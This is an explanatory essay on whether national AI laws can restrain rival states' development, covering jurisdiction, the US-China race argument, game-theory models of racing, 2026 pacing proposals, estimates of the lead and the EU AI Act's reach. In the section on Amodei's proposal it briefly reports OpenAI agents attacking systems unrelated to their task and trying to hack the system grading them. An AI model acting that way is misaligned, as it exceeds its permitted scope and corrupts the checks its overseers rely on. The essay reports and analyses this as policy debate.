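# Can domestic AI rules constrain development by rival states?

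## The argument that national AI laws cannot bind other countries

Most law on artificial intelligence (AI) is domestic, meaning that a single state, or a single bloc in the case of the European Union, makes it. A domestic rule may require a developer to test a model before release, hold a licence, or keep its training runs below a certain size. The companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest current capability, work mostly in the United States and China, and neither country's legislature governs the other's companies. Critics of regulation therefore argue that a strict rule would slow the country that passes it and leave its rivals free to catch up or pull ahead.

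In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A state's law stops at the edge of its jurisdiction, that is, the persons, places and transactions over which it can make law and enforce it.
2. Developers in rival states will carry on regardless.
3. Falling behind those rivals would be worse than the risks the rule would reduce.
4. So the state should not make the rule.

People who use the argument often switch between a weak conclusion and a strong one. The weak conclusion, that a domestic rule is not enough by itself, is hard to deny. If a capable model can do harm across borders, a country that binds only its own developers is still exposed to harm from models developed elsewhere.

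The strong conclusion, that the rule is pointless or harmful, depends on four further conditions. The rule must slow developers down, which depends on what it requires of them. The country's lead, the time by which its best models are ahead of the rival's, must be short enough for the delay to matter. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on American AI policy, treats these as separate questions, and a person can easily answer yes to one and no to the other. The rule must also leave the rival's own development untouched. Finally, its benefits at home must be small, since a law can protect Americans from American products whatever China does.

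### Making law and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make law about conduct abroad from its power to enforce that law. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* lists several grounds besides territory on which states accept such lawmaking. A state may regulate its own nationals overseas, as well as foreign conduct that harms its nationals, threatens its security, or is condemned by the whole world. But it can enforce its laws only on its own territory, so without the other government's help, a law about foreign conduct may remain, in Ryngaert's phrase, "dead-letter".

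The classic authority on the reach of a state's laws is *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* (1927). In August 1926 the French steamship Lotus sank a Turkish vessel on the high seas, eight people died, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey. It reasoned that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory, but may apply its law at home to acts that took place elsewhere. Serdy (2026) writes that the judgment now meets near-universal disapproval, and Ryngaert observes that states in practice look for a recognised ground before they legislate for foreigners. The bar on enforcing law abroad has kept more support, though Ryngaert sees it coming under pressure in cyberspace.

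Congress could make it a crime for anyone on earth to train a model with more than a given amount of compute, the processing power used in training, and could defend the law on security grounds. American inspectors still could not enter a data centre in Hangzhou, but the United States could arrest a visiting executive, fine a local subsidiary or stop a shipment at the port. The claim that law stops at the border is correct for inspectors and police, but a law can still influence foreign developers, because they buy and sell in other countries and read what is published there.

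### The argument in 2023 and since

American technology companies were using the argument before chatbots made AI a public issue. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traced it through earlier fights over competition and privacy law. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had notes at his 2018 testimony to Congress, photographed by the press, that included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The institute pointed out that China was toughening antitrust enforcement against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent.

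The best-known statement of this argument about AI came from someone who was asking for regulation. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, at which Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an agency to license the most capable models, with safety tests and independent audits. When Senator Peter Welch asked what perils such an agency might bring, Altman replied that one was slowing American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He presented this as a danger the rules should be designed to avoid, and told another senator that the controls would need "global effect". Several senators were blunter about a proposed six-month pause in training the largest models. "The world won't wait," said Richard Blumenthal; "Nobody's pausing," said Cory Booker. The psychologist Gary Marcus, also a witness, answered that research is different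 from deployment. A country could keep up with foreign rivals in research and still require a safety review before a product reaches a hundred million people.

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that his firm's podcast, a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), describes as a case for open markets over regulation. He ended the essay by discussing China, and Fortune (2023) quoted him as writing that the West should drive its AI to "absolute global dominance" and "We win, they lose." Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. In 2024 it paid for a website which warned that a Californian safety-testing bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

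Altman moved in the same direction. When he testified before the Senate again in May 2025, he called prior government approval of models "disastrous", Tech Brew (2025) reported. At the same hearing he said the American lead was "not a huge amount of time" and asked for regulation that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). The interests at stake are a reason to ask for evidence, but they do not make the argument wrong. The argument has now been raised against the 2026 calls to slow AI development.

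The fullest early reply came from Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and two co-authors, who disputed in *Foreign Affairs* that an unconstrained China was about to overtake the United States (Toner, Xiao and Ding 2023). Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were two or three years behind, perhaps more. *Forbes* had admired the Chinese model WuDao 2.0 for having ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it reached that count partly by adding several models together. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie with prerecorded clips. Chinese developers also worked under stricter rules than American ones. One Chinese chief executive joked that his country's models could not count to ten, because eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Regulations in force since January 2023 made developers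 responsible for "rumors" that their products spread, and an April draft would have required them to verify that their training data was true.

Toner and colleagues' claim that China trailed by "years, not months" is now out of date. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, in *The Wire China* (2025), describe two Chinese models of 2024, Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3, as matching the performance of the Western frontier. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. China's dependence on American research is no longer one-way either. After R1 came out, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

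Toner and colleagues' point about hardware has held up better than their prediction about regulation. Kahl, in *Foreign Affairs*, estimates that American firms have roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about ten percent. Toner and colleagues expected China's strict rules to hold its firms back, but the firms caught up anyway. This undercuts equally the reassurance that regulation would slow China and the fear that a country which regulates must lose its place.

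### Five routes from a domestic rule to a rival

A government can slow a rival's AI development by withholding supplies, and it needs no enforcement abroad because the law binds the seller at home. Toner and colleagues counted 17 Chinese language models that used chips from the Californian firm Nvidia and only three that used Chinese-made ones. American chip controls rely on that dependence. An export rule is a different law from a safety rule, but one country can pass both, and a government worried that safety testing will delay it by three months might try to delay its rival equally with export controls. These controls work only while the rival lacks a substitute, and they give it a reason to make one.

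A state can influence foreign companies by setting conditions on access to its market. Ryngaert describes how the EU required foreign technology companies to follow its data protection rules if they wanted European customers, and how both the EU and the United States have set human rights and sustainability conditions on imported goods. Lawyers call this the Brussels Effect. The legal basis is territorial, because the sale takes place inside the market, but the company may change its behaviour on another continent. Such conditions do not influence a developer that does not need the market, such as a laboratory that builds models for a rival's army.

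Third, the rule may reduce the knowledge that flows out of the country. Toner and colleagues compared Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives more recent examples. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods for o1, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked at scale and redirected their efforts. Some firms also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models and an interested party in the dispute, has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If copying explains much of a rival's speed,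 a rule that slows the leader also slows the follower, though probably by less. This effect weakens as the follower gets better at original work, and R1 suggests that Chinese laboratories were already quite good at it by early 2025.

Governments also copy one another's laws or cite them in domestic debates. Senator Welch hoped in 2023 that America would lead by getting its own rules right first. There is little evidence for this kind of influence, and the most direct evidence concerns American deregulation. The policy researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one unnamed person's comment, but if it is accurate, American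 regulation might strengthen those people's position.

Finally, a domestic rule can help a state prepare for an international agreement. A state that already licenses and audits its developers has something to offer in a negotiation and some of the means to show that it is complying. A state with no such law would have to promise restraint on behalf of companies it does not control. An agreement also requires the other side to want one. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report a "strong appetite" in China for cooperation on AI risks, but they rely largely on official plans and declarations, which are easy for a government to issue.

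### A two-country game

A simple game makes the disagreement more precise. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between restraint (a rule that slows their own developers) and racing. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both show restraint, 2 if both race, and 1 if it alone shows restraint. Country A's score comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
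|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country B restrains its AI development, country A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 2 points by racing and 1 by restraint. A therefore gains one point by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. The critics have this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, in mind when they argue that a country that legislates alone drops from 2 points to 1.

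Swapping the 4 and the 3 means that both countries prefer joint restraint to winning alone, perhaps because each fears that a rushed model would escape its makers' control.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side now does best to restrain if the other restrains, but still does best to race if the other races. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. A's expected score is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, if it restrains, and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it races. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half. The exact threshold depends on the scores; if restraining alone scored 0 instead of 1, *p* would have to be above two-thirds. The outcome thus depends on trust and on verification, the means by which each side checks what the other is doing. In the first table, neither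 would help without some penalty for cheating.

The order of moves can also matter. Suppose the countries in the first table are America and China, and Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that racing alone would bring China only 2.5 instead of 4, since a slower America would leave less to copy. If America legislates first, visibly, and cannot quickly repeal the law, China does better with restraint (3) than with racing (2.5), and America gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get from a joint race. With the original payoff of 4, China would race and America would get 1. Whether the law benefits America in this example depends on how much China relies on American developers. The five routes can be read as ways of changing these payoffs.

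### What racing does to safety

Neither table accounts for how carefully a country races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which competitors choose how careful to be. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its *s*, and success is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise the project ends in a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as the disaster.

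In the version of the model where no team knows any team's capability, even its own, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. With enmity *e* between teams, winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But lowering safety also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and complete enmity, each team settles on *s* = ½ and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero. Surprisingly, if two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from one half to two thirds.

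In this model, enmity is a number representing the claim that falling behind is worse than the risk. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between an AI system's goals and human ones. The more firmly both sides believe this, the less safe the winning AI system is, including for the people of the country that wins.

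The algebra also gives critics of regulation some support. When capabilities are public, the leading team can adopt a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, and the runner-up then gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake it. A larger lead therefore allows a country more caution, but a rule that requires more than its lead allows may let a less careful rival win. Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real countries, so the model cannot be used to locate that point. Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity through trust and joint projects, and making agreements that let the teams leave the equilibrium together.

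### Whether there is a finishing line

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, reject the assumption behind these arguments that some country will win the AI race. They write that the race to the Moon had an end, but military and commercial AI will keep accumulating with no final stage, and a country that leads one year will have its methods copied the next. A country could win a lasting victory only by using a temporary advantage to disable or subjugate its rival, which hardly anyone who talks of winning the race openly proposes. Arbel and Tokson also see no lasting commercial advantage, since customers switch between models fairly easily.

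Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, because they depend on factories and craft knowledge that nobody can download. AI that improves itself would be a larger exception, since a small lead would compound into a large one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. If their forecast is wrong, the AI race may have something close to a finish line, and the fear of falling behind would regain most of its force.

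Other writers object that China is not in the same race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that Beijing's priority is spreading AI through the economy, and that it has not started a crash programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or outdo people at most mental work. An article in Transformer adds that China's main AI strategy never mentions AGI and that the state has made no concerted move to centralise compute. The article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two sources are not independent. Both also concern the Chinese government's intentions, but a private laboratory can reach the frontier without a state crash programme, as DeepSeek did.

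If no country can permanently win the AI race, a rule that delays a country's developers by a few months sets it back by a few months of advantage. The country can weigh that loss against the harm the rule prevents, as it does when regulating medicines or cars. But the spread of AI advances between countries, which makes falling behind less serious, also keeps leads short. A country with a short lead has little room to delay for safety on its own.

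## The American dispute over slowing AI while China continues

The length of the American lead became a practical question on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked the companies that build frontier models, including his own, to improve them more slowly. Companies would keep training models but take the time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

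Amodei gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing far faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. In 2023, he had seen little sense in calls for a pause, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous system might go wrong. Now he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

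Amodei's plan has three steps. First, a company can give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has unilaterally committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked Washington for a waiver, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify the other's compliance. American law could bring about the first two steps within the United States, but coordination with China requires Beijing's consent.

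Amodei added that democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, a condition that Bauschard (2026) sets out and disputes in *The Race to What?* If they slowed by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei wrote that those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were working to prevent and, if they escaped those risks, could "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones. He therefore agrees with his opponents that falling behind China would be very dangerous, but unlike them he treats the lead as time that American companies may spend on safety.

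In November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to outline a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wanted the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Those controls matter to his plan because a longer American lead would allow a longer slowdown. No federal law yet requires any of the five elements, though Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

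In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's answer to the objection about China, which is that America has other ways to restrain China, must weigh the rivalry against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with all three points, but he criticises Anthropic for racing towards superintelligence in order to set an example on safety. He argues that this induces other companies to race as well, and that the example is "still woefully inadequate".

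### Replies from Washington and Beijing

According to Stanciuc, President Trump replied the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that guardrails were possible but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that he also called the warnings "a hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would consider any slowdown a waste, regardless of what China does.

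Two other Republicans put more weight on China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters reports of their remarks. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose its competitive edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, so it is unclear from Johnson's remark whether he would also oppose a slowdown shorter than America's lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that America must stay ahead. His position is close to that of Amodei, who had cited him approvingly on the danger of a Chinese lead.

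David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's AI adviser, told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If they all followed this advice, the American lead would shrink just as it would under a law, so his objection is hard to reconcile with Trump's. He also overlooks the competition between American companies. A company that slows alone loses customers to the others. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but this time Congress could bind all the players. Garekar found no firm plan there to do so.

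Sacks also accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", in which established firms use rules to hold back newer ones, and suggested that Amodei feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Amodei, though he agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. He doubts that the industry should be the one to police the race, and notes that Anthropic was winning it commercially and preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion.

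Leaders of several Anthropic competitors backed the call, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. Their support counts against the idea that Amodei only wanted to preserve Anthropic's lead, since a freeze would hurt the companies trailing it. The large companies may still share an interest in keeping out small ones. Jensen Huang, who dismissed the risks as overblown, also has an interest in the outcome, because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips.

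Support inside the laboratories predates the essay. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, by the count of the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, asked the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic made sympathetic statements, but the Center for American Progress noted that neither company began a formal pause.

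Chinese commentators noticed the same reluctance. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Qi for an article in *Global Times*, a newspaper under Communist Party control. Ma and the other experts Qi interviewed saw no real conflict between the technology chiefs and the politicians, because they thought both wanted to keep China behind. The foreign ministry's spokesman warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition". *Global Times* can be expected to suspect American motives, but Amodei did say that he wanted to preserve the American lead, and he paired his call with tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Preserving the American lead therefore makes a slowdown easier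 to defend in Washington but harder for Beijing to accept.

### How far behind China is

Amodei's condition requires a figure for the lead, but Bauschard objects that "lead" can mean many things. America might have the best model while China has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A high benchmark score also doesn't supply the minerals, factories and engineers needed to build drones. Bauschard would ask whether any advantage is large enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures and whether it will outlast the next model release. He adds that a very large lead could itself be dangerous, because Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the lead became permanent.

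The published figures mostly compare the quality of models. A lead is usually measured as the time since the leader first reached the follower's current best score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Kimi is the best of the open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. That estimate covers open-weight models from any country, and it measures a skill that matters more to governments than a general score does.

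Other measures make the gap look smaller. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the difference in overall performance between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent and found that the two countries had traded first place on various rankings since early 2025. Converting a percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and the last few points may take a long time to gain on a test that the best models have nearly mastered.

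Raschka and Epoch AI both compared publicly available models, but American companies have stronger models that they have not released. If a laboratory is already using a model that the public will get in four months, a three-month public lead may be seven months, provided that Chinese laboratories are holding nothing back. A change in release policy can also change the measured gap without any change in ability. Garekar recounts that in June 2026 the White House forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for a couple of weeks. A comparison of public models in those weeks would have shown America losing ground.

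As AI does more of the work of building AI, unreleased models matter more, because a company's future pace depends on what it can run internally. The people best placed to know how far the United States is ahead of China work for AI companies, which have reasons to describe the lead as long or short depending on what they are asking the government to do.

### What a three-month lead allows

Suppose American companies lead by three months of progress at the usual pace, then slow to half that pace. If Chinese developers keep their speed, they gain half a month of progress every month and catch up after six months. If half of their progress depends on American progress, they slow to three-quarters of their usual speed, gain a quarter of a month every month, and catch up after twelve months. If all of their progress depends on American progress, both sides move at half speed and China never catches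 up.

Let *L* be the lead, *r* the leader's new pace as a fraction of its old one, and *d* the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's. The follower's speed becomes 1 − *d*(1 − *r*). The gap closes by (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*) each month, so the follower catches up after *L* / [(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)] months. The leader falls behind its old schedule by 1 − *r* each month. Multiplying this rate by the number of months gives the total delay the leader can accumulate before losing first place, which is *L* / (1 − *d*). This total does not depend on *r*, so a long, gentle slowdown gains no more delay than a short, sharp one.

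| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | Months until China draws level, with America at half pace | Total delay America can afford (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 |
| Half | 12 | 6 |
| Three-quarters | 24 | 12 |
| All | Never | No limit |

The first row shows Amodei's condition that democracies may slow only by the amount of their lead, which assumes that China would not slow at all in response. Under that assumption, a three-month lead allows a three-month delay, but Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. For a three-month lead to allow a year's delay, three-quarters of Chinese progress would have to depend on American progress. With a six-month lead, half would have to. Otherwise the extra year has to come from an agreement with China or from controls that slow its developers directly.

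The calculation assumes that all the speeds are constant, but they probably are not. If AI systems speed up research, a leader that gives up three months of progress may also lose some of the acceleration those months would have brought. The dependence would also take time to show, because even a developer that only copied would have three months of existing American work to absorb before the slowdown affected it.

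### How much China's progress depends on America's

The claim that American regulation would also slow China assumes that Chinese developers depend on American advances. Toner and colleagues described this dependence in 2023, and nobody has measured how much of it remains.

Copying is the most direct evidence that Chinese AI progress depends on American models. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that Chinese companies use distillation to build near-frontier models without costly innovation. He cited a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of running "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for distillation. OpenAI competes with the companies it accused, and even if every accusation is true, that does not establish how much of their progress comes from copying.

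The gap in computing power offers indirect evidence of whether China keeps up by copying American models. Kahl's estimate gives American firms about seven times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, and Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. By a rule of thumb that the blogger Scott Alexander used in 2025, a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, so a sevenfold advantage would be worth roughly ten to twenty months. Yet the gap between publicly released models is about three months. Copying could explain the difference, in which case China would slow down when America does. But the difference could also come from unreleased American models, or from American firms using their chips to serve customers instead of training new systems, and neither of those would make China slow down with America.

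Stanford found that Chinese models have sometimes come first, which a developer that only copied could not manage. This finding and DeepSeek's quick match of OpenAI's o1 are evidence against heavy dependence, and they are hard to reconcile with a dependence as high as three-quarters.

Alexander wrote that the best-known Chinese models were trained mainly on American chips, some stockpiled before the export controls and some smuggled in later. A slowdown by American laboratories would not reduce the computing power of those chips.

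Chinese companies might also choose not to overtake American ones. Andrew Lohn (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that American companies want the most capable system regardless of cost, while Chinese companies want the widest reach and offer free models that are good enough for many uses. A company seeking reach may see little reason to pay to advance the frontier if American companies stop doing so. Its aims could change, however, once it could easily take the lead.

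### Whether safety rules cost too little to matter

Some defenders of regulation reply that the worry is exaggerated because safety rules cost little. Alexander estimated the cost in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered the bills then under discussion, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and tell the government if so.

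He estimated the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, which is at most 0.1 percent of the $25 billion or more it would cost to train a model such as GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. The combined 2 percent would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

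By Alexander's rule of thumb, a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If the lead in time grows with the logarithm of compute, a 2 percent increase in cost is worth about 0.9 percent of that, or three to six days, which is small even compared with a three-month lead. He also compared this loss with the effect of selling advanced chips to China, which by one estimate he cites would cut the American advantage to about twofold. He found it odd that some of the people most alarmed by safety rules favoured the sales.

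Alexander's estimate covers testing and disclosure, but Amodei's proposals go further. Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators resemble the rules in the estimate. A speed limit does not, because it is meant to slow progress and would fail if it delayed a company by only a few days. By the same rule of thumb, a measure that doubled the cost of training would use up three and a half to seven months of lead. Defenders of "safety regulation" who cite Alexander's figures and critics who cite the lead lost in a pause are often discussing different laws.

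Some policies described as pacing would not slow AI development at present. IFP, for example, recommends guidelines for managing rapid gains in ability, better intelligence on foreign AI, and a consortium to develop verification technology. It also wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in America. A rule that held back each finished model for thirty days would slow developers somewhat. They would lose a month of sales on each model, but they could train the next one while they waited, so the delays need not add up. The rule would reduce the research lead much less than the commercial lead.

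Alexander anticipated part of this objection. He conceded that future rules might slow American AI substantially, and thought the danger from China would then be a relevant reply, especially if China had solved its chip shortage, as he expected it to in the 2030s. The calls for stronger measures came within about a year, and his assumption of a one-to-two-year lead already looks too generous for public models. He also thought some rules outside his estimate could do real damage, such as a 2024 Colorado law that requires yearly impact assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions. Such a law discourages people from using AI at all, and in his view China hopes to win by using AI.

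He then argued that safety rules might even help America against China. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, and the precautions that contain a dangerous model would also protect it from Chinese spies. Chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. American caution might help advocates of safety in China, and a small rule now might prevent a drastic one after an accident.

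Invented numbers can illustrate the last of these. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of an accident that would lead Washington to stop frontier work for six months. The expected loss is about 18 days. A rule that halved the chance of an accident would save nine of those days. If the rule added 1 percent to training costs, it would use up two or three days of the American lead, but if it doubled training costs, it would use up months.

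## The EU AI Act and developers outside Europe

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers any company, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Europe has few frontier developers of its own, so a law that covered only European companies would miss most of the models Europeans use. The Act is the clearest attempt so far to influence foreign AI developers through market access.

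Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it supplies it in the course of business, even for free. The preamble mentions direct downloads, so a laboratory in Hangzhou that publishes its model's weights may be covered. The scope is wider for AI systems, the products built on models. Article 2, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 2 AI Act*, also covers systems run abroad if people use the output in the EU. A firm in Shanghai that used AI to screen job applicants for an employer in Munich would have to comply.

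### Duties and exclusions

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and need no representative, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

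Systemic risk here means large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The provider must then test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Crossing the Act's threshold only adds duties, whereas some proposed treaties would use a compute threshold to limit training.

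A strong model can stay below the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Yet Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described V3 as one of the models that matched the Western frontier in 2024. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it must justify doing so.

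The Act has two exclusions that matter for rivalry between states. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Centre for Future Generations (2026) notes that the Act leaves AI in armed conflict to humanitarian law and the member states. The Act also does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. It therefore largely excludes an army's targeting system and a laboratory's strongest unreleased model, which would probably be the first concerns of a government worried about a rival.

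### What the Commission can do to a provider

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate a model, if necessary by requesting access to its source code. Under Article 93, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the Commission "may request providers to" restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is narrower than the power to restrict sales described in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot itself keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose.

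The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could owe up to 30 percent of it, a far larger share than a large company could, provided the Commission could collect the money. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a provider can be fined for withholding information, denying access to a model or ignoring a request to withdraw it.

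### A Chinese developer's options

A company in Hangzhou that had trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations could sell access to European businesses without a licence, but it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Before the launch, it would also have to appoint a European representative, prepare its documents, copyright policy and data summary, and carry out the safety work required for systemic risk.

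A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither Meta nor any major Chinese developer was on the list. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, found that major Chinese developers were also absent from a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, where the only Chinese company named was the computer maker Lenovo.

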